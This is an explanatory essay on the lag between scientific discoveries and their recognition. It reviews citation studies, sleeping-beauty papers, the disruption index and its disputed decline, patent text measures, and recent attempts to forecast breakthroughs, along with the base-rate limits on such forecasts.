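Four famous inventions are too few to show how long recognition usually takes. Other researchers have studied hundreds or millions of cases. Some started with finished technologies and looked for the research behind them. Others used citations, the references that scientists and patent applicants make to earlier work, which leave a dated record of who built on what.

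Citations and the time from discovery to use both measure the recognition lag only indirectly. The time from discovery to use includes years when people understood the discovery but were waiting for something else, such as the clear glass fibre needed to use lasers in telecommunications. A citation shows that somebody used a paper, but people can admire a paper for years without citing it.

### Tracing technologies back to research

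In the 1960s the US Defense Department used Project Hindsight to find out what its spending on research had achieved. Its teams compared each of 20 weapons systems with one that had done a similar job 10 to 20 years earlier. They then looked for the pieces of research and development, or "events", behind the improvement. An event counted only if the team could show that it had helped make a working weapon possible.

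The teams found 710 events, of which *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only two events, or 0.3 per cent, came from undirected science, meaning research intended to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. Nearly 95 per cent began with a recognised defence need. Most events reached use within about two decades, since only about a tenth had happened by the time engineers designed the earlier system.

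An early version of these results caused an uproar in 1966 (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study, TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968). It covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the videotape recorder, ferrites (magnetic ceramics) and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas). The researchers traced 341 events and classed about 70 per cent as "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge. Another 20 per cent was research with a practical mission, and 10 per cent was development.

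The TRACES events were also much older. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 30 per cent of the non-mission events happened at least 30 years before the innovation, 70 per cent at least 20 years before, and 85 per cent at least 10 years before. For mission-oriented events, the figures were 22, 38 and 62 per cent. So half of the non-mission events came roughly 25 years or more before the innovation.

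The usual explanation for the opposite conclusions is that the Hindsight teams looked only at work done after the Second World War, while TRACES went back 50 years or more. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that Hindsight would probably have found a significant role for basic science too if it had looked back 50 years.

Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were non-mission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 development. A 20-year limit would have removed 70 per cent of the non-mission events, leaving 21, and 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones, leaving about 12. If all 10 development events remained, non-mission research would still make up nearly half the total. On this rough estimate, a short horizon explains some of the gap, but nowhere near all of it.

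The rest must come from other choices. The Hindsight teams studied only what had changed between two generations of a weapon, so they left out any science that both generations relied on. Most of the weapons came from long programmes with a stated purpose, whereas TRACES included scientific instruments and a laboratory technique. TRACES sorted research by the scientist's motive, while Hindsight first separated science from technology and then divided the science by whether someone had assigned the problem. Each study's findings also supported the budget of the agency that paid for it.

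In either case, a count that weights all events equally can't show which one was decisive. One of Hindsight's few basic-science events was the invention of the transistor, which counted the same as an improvement to a single component, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Sherwin and Isenson doubted that any single event was decisive, since they attributed most of the improvement in weapons to many innovations working together.

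#### Medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known study of this kind in medicine in 1976. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances since the 1940s in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs. The list included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of specialists, they then selected 529 key papers that had made these advances possible. In 41 per cent of the papers, the research had no clinical aim at the time. This was a strict test, because they counted a paper as clinical if its author even briefly mentioned an interest in a medical problem.

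In 1916, Jay McLean, a medical student, came across heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, while looking for substances that make blood clot. John Gibbon needed it for the first successful operation with a heart-lung machine in 1953. Most of those 37 years went into developing the machine, and doctors had been giving heparin to patients since the 1930s.

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues studied such delays more systematically in 2008. For 32 medical treatments, they measured the time from the first published description to the first heavily cited study reporting that the treatment worked. The median was 24 years, close to the TRACES figure for non-mission research.

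The 41 per cent figure depends on the experts' choice of papers. In 2003, Jonathan Grant and colleagues traced advances in the care of newborn babies by following citations backwards. They classed only between 2 and 21 per cent of the earlier research as basic, and concluded that Comroe and Dripps's method was neither repeatable nor reliable. The figures are not directly comparable, because "basic" and "not clinically oriented" are different categories, but they differ enough to make relying on any one of them unwise.

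Like the four case histories, all these studies began with successes, so they don't show what share of research without a practical aim ever became useful. Even when a scientist had no practical aim, a better-informed colleague might have seen a use for the work.

### Papers that nobody cited for years

Citations to most papers peak within a few years and then decline, but a few papers go almost unnoticed for decades before researchers suddenly begin to cite them. Anthony van Raan of Leiden University named these papers *sleeping beauties* in 2004. He described each one by how long it went with few citations, how few it received in that period, and how often it was cited afterwards. A paper was in "deep sleep" if it averaged at most one citation a year.

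Van Raan found that the number of sleeping beauties N followed a rough formula:

N ∝ s^(−2.7) × d^(2.5) × w^(−6.6)

Here s is the length of the sleep in years, d is the average citations per year during the sleep, and w is the average citations per year in the four years after it. Papers that sleep twice as long are about 6.5 times as rare, since 2^2.7 ≈ 6.5. Papers that get twice as many citations a year after waking are almost 100 times as rare. On this evidence, a long sleep followed by great influence is very unusual.

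Qing Ke and colleagues came to a different view in 2015 after studying 22 million papers. They thought the cut-offs in earlier definitions were arbitrary and replaced them with a single number, the beauty coefficient B:

1. Plot the paper's citations for each year, from publication (year 0) to the year with the most citations (year m).
2. Draw a straight line from the first point to the peak.
3. For each year t, subtract the paper's actual citations cₜ from the height of the line ℓₜ, and divide by cₜ, or by 1 if cₜ is zero.
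4. Add up the results: B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

Suppose a paper receives no citations in years 0 to 9 and then peaks at 20 in year 10. The line from year 0 to the peak rises by two citations a year, so B = 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations follow the line scores zero.

Ke's team found a continuous range of scores with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Delayed recognition is therefore a matter of degree, and moderate delays are common. Extreme ones are rare, though some of the highest-scoring papers drew few citations for more than 50 years.

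Old papers often begin to attract citations because of new work, sometimes in another field. Van Raan's example was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that tries to unite gravity with the other forces. It was rarely cited until 1995, when Joseph Polchinski's work on string theory made it relevant. One of Ke's top papers, published by William Hummers and Richard Offeman in 1958, described a way to make graphite oxide. Its citations rose sharply after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, because chemists could use the method to make a related material in bulk. A reader in 1958 could have judged the method correctly and still had no reason to expect this later use.

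But citations can also make a famous paper look neglected. Another of Ke's sleeping beauties is the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Leading physicists saw at once that the paper raised a deep question, and Niels Bohr published a reply within months. Citations took off only in the 1990s, as physicists began to use entanglement, the effect the paper had drawn attention to, for computing and secure communication. The beauty coefficient measures the delay in use, which in this case was far longer than the recognition lag.

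### The disruption index

Citation counts show how much people used a paper, but not whether it changed the direction of their work. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the *disruption index* to measure this in patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- a is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
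- b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index, D = (a − b) / (a + b + c), runs from −1 to 1. If later authors cite a paper without its sources, the paper has presumably replaced them, and D is high. If they keep citing the sources too, the paper has added to earlier work, and D is low or negative.

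The score depends on when someone calculates it. Suppose a paper introduces a new method. Authors in the first year compare it with the old methods and cite both, while most later authors simply use the new one.

| Time since publication | a | b | c | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 8 | 40 | −0.12 |
| Ten years | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |

The paper looks like a small addition to existing work after one year, but like a breakthrough after ten. On the day of publication all three numbers are zero, so D is 0/0, which is undefined. Researchers usually wait five years, and *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) cites advice to allow at least three.

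The disruption score D is based entirely on evidence that others have built on a paper, so it can't show whether people could have recognised an advance early. It can be used to identify which papers turned out to matter, and so to check predictions from another source.

#### Ten breakthroughs and a measure of novelty

*Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) compares disruption with *atypicality*, which can be measured on the day a paper appears. Atypicality is how unusual the combinations of journals in a paper's reference list are. For each pair of journals, the measure compares how often papers cite the two together with how often they would by chance. A sociology paper that also cites a physics journal will score high. If breakthroughs come from combining distant ideas, as a popular theory of innovation holds, atypicality should help identify them.

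The team used a 2019 survey in which 20 researchers from five countries nominated papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. The table shows the ten disruptive papers with the most nominations. A higher novelty score means more unusual references.

| Paper | Disruption | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick (1953), structure of DNA | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Mandelbrot (1967), fractal coastlines | 0.95 | −4.68 |
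| Lorenz (1963), chaos | 0.81 | 2.27 |
| Turing (1936), computable numbers | 0.71 | −13.75 |
| Watts and Strogatz (1998), small-world networks | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| Vaswani and colleagues (2017), the transformer | 0.46 | not available |
| Blei and colleagues (2003), topic modelling | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Wynn (1992), arithmetic in infants | 0.36 | −3.12 |
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1983), simulated annealing | 0.29 | 17.36 |
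| Nash (1951), game theory | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The average disruption score is 0.58, compared with 0.10 for papers that won Nobel Prizes. But only the paper on small-world networks would rank among the most novel 5 per cent of papers, which have novelty scores above 23.4. Turing's paper, which MacIntyre used as an example of a radically new concept, counts as conventional because any young logician of the time would have cited the same seven references. Li and colleagues argue that Turing's originality lay in how he challenged those sources.

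Across 41 million papers, those with more unusual combinations of references tended to have lower disruption scores, so an observer who chose papers on that basis would have done slightly worse than chance at finding disruptive ones. The formula may account for part of this, because papers that draw on many fields often have long reference lists, and each extra reference gives later papers another chance to be counted in b or c. Li's team found the same pattern with a second measure of breadth, but that measure is also based on the references.

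The gap between 0.58 and 0.10 is large partly because the ten papers in the table are the disruptive papers that researchers named most often in the survey, and so the most famous. All the disruptive papers they nominated averaged 0.21. Nine landmark papers chosen by the editors of *Nature* averaged 0.15, not far above the Nobel papers, though even 0.15 is in the top 1 per cent of all papers. A disruptive paper picked at random from the survey would score higher than a randomly picked consolidating paper 83 per cent of the time.

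Li and colleagues also found that the most disruptive papers had higher beauty coefficients than the most novel ones. Novel papers tended to attract attention quickly and then lose it, while disruptive papers gained influence over a longer period. This is the best large-scale evidence here that work which changes a field takes longer to catch on. The comparison is only with novel papers, so it doesn't show that disruptive papers usually go unnoticed at first. Watson and Crick's ideas about DNA, for example, caught on quickly.

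An earlier version of the study, *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), suggests that new theories displace old ones faster than new methods do. Its examples include Watson and Crick, whose model of DNA displaced a rival from the same year, and Watts and Strogatz, whose work displaced a 1967 experiment after three decades. But these figures measure how long the old idea survived before the new paper appeared, not how long the new idea then waited for recognition.

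#### Important work that scores low

The first draft of the human genome, published in 2001, has a disruption score of −0.005. Biologists who use the draft still cite earlier genetics, so the formula scores one of the largest achievements in modern biology as a minor consolidation. Such cases may be typical. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's annual "Breakthrough of the Year" awards, in which 77 per cent answered a known question in a way that agreed with existing theory and only 11 per cent challenged earlier work.

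Leibel's team also tested the index against scientists' opinions of their own research. The team compared disruption scores for 1,214 papers that researchers in Norway had rated as groundbreaking or not. The papers rated groundbreaking scored slightly lower than the same researchers' other work. The researchers were lenient, rating 27 per cent of the papers groundbreaking, far more than can have transformed a field. But the team compared papers by the same author, so a general tendency for some researchers to overrate their own work can't explain the result.

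Small details of citation can also change a score greatly. On 11 November 1974, two teams of physicists announced that they had independently found the same particle, which showed that there was a fourth kind of quark. Their papers appeared in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Later authors cited both, and each of these citations counted as b, which lowered both papers' scores. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, reports that the cross-citation moved the papers from the top 4 per cent to the bottom 1 per cent. A newer measure places each paper on a map of the whole citation network and compares the work it drew on with the work it inspired. This measure puts both papers in the top 7 per cent, but it also needs years of later citations.

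### The dispute over declining disruption

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive. They had scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for disruptiveness. In the social sciences, for example, the average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010. Politicians cited the result in debates about research funding.

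Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to how the formula scores papers and patents for which the database lists no references. For these, b and c are zero, so D = a/a = 1 as soon as anyone cites them. Park's data contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this perfect score, which a fault in the plotting software had hidden from the charts. Holst's team checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a perfect score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such errors are more common in older records. When the team removed the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

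*Nature* published this critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, three years after Holst's team submitted the critique. Park, Leahey and Funk had already argued in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics used a poor substitute for the original database, which isn't public. A fifth of the records they could check were not research, and the sample included 26 Dr. Seuss books. When they applied the critics' own statistical correction to the original data, the disruptiveness of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel Prize paper (0.131).

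A decline of 0.082 is not zero, so VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, went too far in announcing that "almost the entire decline" disappears. The critics' title in *Nature* is more careful, saying that the errors "can partially drive" the decline. But 0.082 is far smaller than the falls that made headlines in 2023. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, stresses that the result is statistically significant, but with 22 million papers even a trivial difference would be.

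A separate objection is *citation inflation*. Researchers publish more papers each year, with longer reference lists, so old sources collect more citations regardless of the paper being scored. If a paper has a = 30, b = 10 and c = 60, its D is 0.2. If longer reference lists then add 100 papers to c, D falls to 0.1, although nobody has changed their opinion of the paper. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) corrected for this, and The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026) reports their finding that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Their earlier paper, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), describes a reanalysis by other researchers who restored missing patent citations and found rising disruption in several areas of computing and communications.

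In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies of the question and find that most point to a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this inventory. Many of the studies share the weaknesses of citation data, though some use texts or products instead. In *Disruption eruption*, the research policy specialists Curry and Waltman (2026) declined to take a side and said that closed data made the dispute so hard to resolve. In *Meta Morsels 3* (October 2026), Curry still considered the question unsettled but saw signs of a compromise.

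For anyone hoping to spot important work, the errors matter more than the trend. A perfect disruption score often reflects a gap in the database. Even when the data are sound, it may mean only that one or two people cited an obscure work.

### Comparing the words of patents

Patent citations are of little help for the nineteenth century, because the US Patent Office began printing them only in 1947. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy (2021) used the words of the patents instead. They reasoned that an important patent should differ from the patents before it and resemble those that come after it, and tested this on about nine million US patents going back to 1840:

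1. Count how often each term appears in a patent, and give more weight to terms that were rare in earlier patents. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use "alternating current", so the phrase gets a high weight there, even though it later became common.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of patents by comparing their weighted terms. The result is 0 if they share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions.
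3. Add up the patent's similarities to those of the previous five years (backward similarity) and to those of a later period, such as the next ten years (forward similarity).
4. Divide forward similarity by backward similarity to get the patent's importance.

If a patent's similarity scores total 40 with earlier patents and 120 with later ones, its importance is 120 divided by 40, or 3. A patent in a crowded field may resemble later patents just as closely, but it will also resemble earlier ones, which lowers its score.

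Kelly and colleagues found that patents with high scores on the measure went on to receive more citations, and that their owners' shares tended to rise more when the patent was granted. They also collected about 250 patents that historians and others had singled out as important, such as those for the telegraph and the telephone. These scored well above ordinary patents, and for the older ones the text measure worked much better than citations. Industries with more high-scoring patents also had faster productivity growth afterwards. Park and colleagues report that the landmark patents do fairly well on the disruption index too, with the 37 granted since 1980 averaging 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents.

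All these tests were retrospective, but the formula separates what an observer can know early from what they can learn only later. An examiner could calculate backward similarity on the day a patent is filed and see that its language is unusual. Forward similarity depends on what other inventors write over the following years. Many patents are unusual because they describe something that nobody wants, and only forward similarity distinguishes these from the important ones.

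#### How rare the important patents are

In *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) ranked each of 4.7 million US patents against others in its industry on three measures: citations in the first five years, new combinations of keywords, and disruption. To decide how to combine the ranks, they used 105 patents belonging to members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame, including one for the gene-editing method CRISPR.

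The best fit came from scoring each patent by its lowest rank on any measure. A patent that beats 95 per cent of its rivals on disruption and 90 per cent on novelty, but only 40 per cent on citations, scores 0.40. This keeps a high score on disruption alone from lifting obscure patents with perfect disruption scores, 53 per cent of which have only one citation.

The Hall of Fame admitted the inventors an average of 19.8 years after the patent was granted. This is an upper limit on the recognition lag, because such honours usually come long after specialists have noticed an invention. The combined score is available after five years, so it could in principle identify an important patent well before its inventor is honoured.

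High scores are hard to use because Hall of Fame patents are so rare. The 105 Hall of Fame patents are about one in 45,000 of the total, while 10,804 patents score at least 0.90. Even if all 105 were in this group, which Ashouri and colleagues don't report, they would make up just under 1 per cent of it. The Hall of Fame leaves out many important inventions, so the share of valuable patents in the group must be higher. But an official who watched all 10,804 would still spend most of the time on patents that never became famous, and would be starting five years after the patents were granted.

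## Attempts to detect breakthroughs early

Several research groups have tried to find important work sooner than the combined patent score can, usually by tracking whole topics instead of single papers or patents. Most have tested their methods only on past discoveries. A few have also published forecasts before anyone could know the outcome.

### Watching scientists change topic

The best-developed system belongs to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that pays for much of America's medical research. Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, report that it can recognise a promising topic up to twelve years before the breakthrough itself. It uses PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, explains the method to other biologists,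 and the program's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *predictivebreakthroughs*, gives the order of the steps:

1. Take all the papers published up to a given year, and link two papers if later papers often cite them together. Drop the weak links.
2. Divide this network into clusters, which are groups of papers with many links to one another. Each cluster represents a research topic.
3. Repeat this for every year from 1981 to 2017, leaving out anything published later.
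4. Match each cluster with the clusters it grew from in the previous year. This gives each topic a history, including any splits and mergers.
5. Measure how fast each cluster is growing, how closely its papers are linked, how heavily scientists cite them for their age and field, and what share of them is new since the previous year.
6. Use the histories of known breakthroughs to fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of these measurements into a probability. Apply it to other topics, then filter the results to decide which to flag.

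A cluster's share of new papers was the strongest single sign of a coming breakthrough. If 120 of a cluster's 300 papers are new, the share is 40 per cent. Topics that led to breakthroughs had also merged with other topics more often than usual. Journal standing was much less useful, since 135 ordinary clusters appeared in more heavily cited journals, on average, than the breakthrough clusters did.

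Davis's team built the formula from 21 breakthroughs that had won major prizes. Kristine Willis, a co-author, says that all 21 showed the pattern. In *Making Our Own Luck*, she says it appeared on average five years before the discovery and up to thirty years before the prize. These cases are a weak test of the method because the team used them to design it.

The team then looked for the same pattern in other topics. Townson reports that the method flagged 18 clusters in two periods, 1994–1997 and 2014–2017, and that 16 have won major awards. Willis says that all 18 came from 1994–1997 and that 17 led to a breakthrough. Willis's dates are more plausible, because the method flags four or five topics a year, or 16 to 20 in four years. The counts of successes are compatible, because Willis includes a topic that won no award. It was the development of questionnaires to measure the quality of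 life of people with HIV, which Willis considers an overlooked breakthrough. The other topic without an award, a class of painkillers that included Vioxx, met all the criteria, but the manufacturer withdrew Vioxx five years after its approval because it caused heart problems.

A success rate of about nine in ten is impressive for such rare events, but the test was retrospective. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, adds that the 21 breakthroughs date from 1984 to 2014 and that the team chose them from prize-winning discoveries, not from all candidates. The test period of 1994–1997 falls within that span. With hindsight, people may also find some award for almost any large, busy topic. One of Willis's examples is a less invasive way to repair swollen arteries, which won a surgeon an innovation award from the American College of Surgeons. To show how much the method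 adds, someone would have to search just as hard for awards among fast-growing topics that the method did not flag.

#### What the signal measures

The NIH method responds to the rush of research that follows a discovery, as it did with leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified the gene in 1994, and three papers in 1995 showed that it produced a hormone controlling body weight. The method flags the topic in the data for 1996, 14 years before Friedman shared a Lasker Award, a leading prize in medicine.

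Willis thinks that a foundational advance, "or something like it", attracts scientists, who "vote with their feet" by changing what they work on. NIH says the program counts the new papers in each topic and looks for higher citation rates. Both descriptions imply that the method detects people starting to build on an idea. It can help a funder who doesn't follow the field recognise an advance sooner, but the scientists who moved into the topic had already seen its promise.

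Willis begins with Katalin Karikó, who struggled for years to win grants for the work on mRNA that later made Covid vaccines possible. The method could not have helped Karikó while few others were interested. NIH's *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs* lists mRNA vaccines as an example, but the literature it describes already included encouraging results from animal studies and human trials. Other detectors have the same limitation. In *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan wait two to three years for citations before picking out candidate papers.

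*Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (Arabi and Hutchins, 2026), a sister project, applied a similar method to drugs. It looked for topics that would later contain the decisive clinical trials of an approved drug. For 99 approved drugs, the model flagged about 80 per cent of the topics before approval, and 65 per cent at least eight years before. For the 29 drugs whose phase 2 trials could be dated, the model flagged the topic before phase 2 in 86 per cent of cases.

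The model could predict which disease was likely to get a new treatment, but not which drug it would be. Arabi and Hutchins also tried it on 21 drugs that had looked promising and then failed in large trials. It had flagged the topics of 13 of them, an average of seven years before the failure. One of the 13 was iniparib, a cancer drug, but olaparib and niraparib, which are of the same class and for the same use, later succeeded. The model had also flagged 81 of the approved drugs, and Arabi and Hutchins found no significant difference in how often it flagged the two groups. They report a p-value of 0.55, but the same test on their counts gives about 0.08, so the model may have been slightly able to distinguish failed drugs from approved ones.

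### Predicting which ideas people will combine

If breakthroughs come from combining distant ideas, a forecaster might look for pairs of ideas that researchers are about to combine. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues tried this in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026), using OpenAlex, a free index that labels research papers with concepts such as "quantum algorithm". For each year from 1990 to 2023, they built a network of the concepts used in quantum computing, linking two concepts if enough papers carried both labels. They then trained a program to predict which pairs would be linked one to five years later.

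One of the most useful clues was the Adamic–Adar score:

AA = Σ 1/log N(w)

The sum covers every concept w linked to both members of the pair, and N(w) is w's total number of links. With natural logarithms, a shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43 to the score, while one with 1,000 links adds 0.14. Two concepts that share an obscure neighbour are therefore rated more likely to become linked than two that share one as general as "algorithm".

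Maillart and colleagues measured success with the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the probability that the program scored a random pair that later has a link higher than a random pair that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. This program scored between 0.954 and 0.967 in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and brain implants, even when predicting five years ahead.

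These scores overstate the program's foresight. For the longest forecasts, the most useful clue was whether the pair already had a link, so part of the score comes from predicting that existing links will last. Errors in the index may also be mistaken for discoveries. The program once predicted stronger ties between quantum technologies and "Generative Grammar", a theory in linguistics. Maillart and colleagues take this as a sign that machine learning and quantum computing are converging, but mislabelled papers seem a likelier explanation.

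Patents allow a similar test. Patent offices give each patent one or more codes for the technologies it involves. In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to treat these codes as words and learn their meanings from the surrounding text. They scored how similar the contexts of two codes were, using the closest 1 per cent of matches between patents with one code and patents with the other. A rising score means that inventors in separate fields are starting to describe their work in similar terms.

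Using patents from 2006 to 2010, the team took pairs of codes that had never appeared together and predicted which would combine in later years. A pair counted as a success only if it went on to combine much more often than chance would explain. The AUC was about 0.94, compared with 0.86 for a model some 25 times larger that had no special treatment of the codes.

Pairs of fields that first combined in 2023 were already more alike than random pairs in 2006, so Fenoaltea and colleagues say the signal appears almost 20 years in advance. This overstates the warning, since two branches of engineering can resemble each other for decades without combining. The steady increase in similarity between 2006 and 2023 is better evidence that the fields were converging.

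This test counts a new link between concepts as a success whether or not it leads to a breakthrough. Refrigeration and wireless networking, for example, would count if they began to appear together in patents, even if nobody wanted the resulting products. Maillart and colleagues say that they predict the precursors of breakthroughs and have not tested whether the predicted links lead to influential work. They also found that many links soon disappear.

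### Why an accurate test can give mostly false alarms

Even a detector that does well on the right target may be hard to use if that target is rare. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is decisive, and that a test gives the right answer for 95 per cent of the decisive candidates and for 95 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 candidates, the results would be:

| | Decisive | Not decisive | Total |
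|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true, or 1.9 per cent. In general, if p is the base rate, s is the share of decisive candidates that the test catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags, the proportion of true alarms is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate f would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The test is still informative, because a flagged candidate is 19 times as likely as the average candidate to be decisive, and an unflagged one is almost certainly not decisive.

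The AUC doesn't measure what share of flagged pairs are successes, because it compares one success with one failure at a time, however rare successes are. In Fenoaltea's main test, only 1 pair in 20,000 counted as a success. With an AUC of 0.94, a cut-off could catch 80 per cent of the successes while wrongly flagging 9 per cent of the other pairs. About one in 2,250 flagged pairs would then be a success.

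Arabi and Hutchins report an F1 score of 0.84, which is also higher than it would be in use, because they calculated it on a sample with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful topics. If precision and recall were both 84 per cent on that sample, the model would wrongly flag 16 per cent of the unsuccessful topics. Among 50,000 topics, 100 of which would lead to a drug, it would correctly flag 84 and wrongly flag nearly 8,000. For their forecasts from 2025 data, they kept only topics that had scored highly for three years in a row, and listed 43.

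The NIH method avoids many false alarms by flagging only four or five topics a year out of roughly 50,000, so it probably misses some breakthroughs. Willis accepts that this is possible and that the method's accuracy is hard to estimate from so few cases.

### Forecasts published in advance

Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack, who specialise in mapping research, were among the first to publish forecasts that others could check. In a 2020 study described by Gracia, they divided the papers in the Scopus database into about 100,000 groups and predicted which would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. They scored themselves with the *critical success index*, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The index leaves out the thousands of groups they correctly predicted would not grow that fast. With 10 hits, 15 misses and 15 false alarms, for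 example, it is 10/40, or 25 per cent.

An earlier US intelligence research programme had set a threshold of 25 per cent, which the study passed in six of nine fields. The study also listed ten groups forecast to grow exceptionally after 2018, with the results to be reported once the data for 2021 were available. Gracia looked for those results and did not find them. The forecast was only partly prospective, since more than half of the three-year period had passed when the paper came out in September 2020.

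Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts 'seminal' research* reports another checkable forecast. A system called Delphi predicted that 50 papers from 2018 would end up in the top 5 per cent. A random list of 50 would contain two or three such papers, which gives a baseline for judging the forecast. But the top 5 per cent includes a very large number of papers, few of which can be decisive.

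Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. They found that some topics stay small for years and then surge within one to three years. For instance, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models before 2023, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025. Other topics, such as reinforcement learning, grew more steadily.

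One study defined four warning signs based on how a topic's publications change over time, fixed the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, and tested the signs on the surges of 2023 to 2025. In the test, 13.5 per cent of topics surged, and the signs had a precision of 27 per cent and a recall of 63 per cent. Out of 1,000 topics, 135 would surge. The signs would flag 315, including 85 of those 135, which leaves 230 false alarms and 50 misses. A flagged topic was therefore twice as likely to surge as one picked at random. The critical success index was 23 per cent, just below the intelligence programme's threshold, although the two tasks differ.

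Fixing the thresholds on earlier years makes this a better test than most, but it was still retrospective, because Khanbayov and Kurban, who published in June 2026, already knew that language models had taken off when they chose which signs to look for. Their forecast for 2026 to 2028 is a prospective test. It covers reasoning and test-time compute (letting a model calculate for longer before it answers), AI agents, language models that also handle images and other media, retrieval-augmented generation, and world models, which learn to simulate an environment.

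These topics were already fairly well known by then. Retrieval-augmented models, for example, had passed BackTrend's growth test in 2024. Conference papers are also a late source of evidence. The number of accepted papers on language models surged in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the models famous and five years after OpenAI released GPT.

### Gracia's sealed bets

Sébastien Gracia works for Loxyn, a French company that sells lists of emerging research topics. Gracia's paper proposes a way to judge such lists that would work for any method:

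1. Choose a date, here 30 June of year Y, and use only information available by then.
2. Fix the population of candidate topics.
3. List exactly twenty of them. Forecasters can't then keep adding topics until some succeed.
4. Fix the verdict rule. If n(y) is the number of papers on a topic in year y, the topic is a *champion* if n(Y+3) is at least 3 × n(Y−1) and at least 100. It is a *failure* if n(Y+3) is no more than 0.7 × n(Y−1). Anything else gets no verdict.
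5. Fix the comparison. Work out how many champions and failures twenty topics drawn at random from the same candidates would include, and how many champions a perfect list could include.
6. Seal the list by calculating its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and recording the fingerprint with a date in the public ledger of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin.

For a list dated June 2025, a topic with 40 papers in 2024 would need 120 in 2028 to become a champion. One with 20 papers would need 100, because of the minimum. About 1 in 70 of the topics that Gracia tracks in PubMed are champions.

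Gracia first tried the rules on past data, with a list for each year from 2017 to 2022. This made 120 places in all.

| How the list was chosen | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection, a public method that looks for sudden surges | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
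| Gracia's detector | 85 | 3 |
| Highest possible number of champions | 114 | – |

The detector found 85 champions, 3.2 times as many as a random draw from its own candidates. Some topics appeared in more than one year, so the 85 include 63 different topics. The ratio was between 2.5 and 5 under nine other versions of the verdict rule. Choosing the candidates contributed more than ranking them, since it raised the number of champions expected by chance from 1.8 to 26.7. Loxyn keeps the ranking method and the rule for choosing candidates secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the result or work out what the detector responds to.

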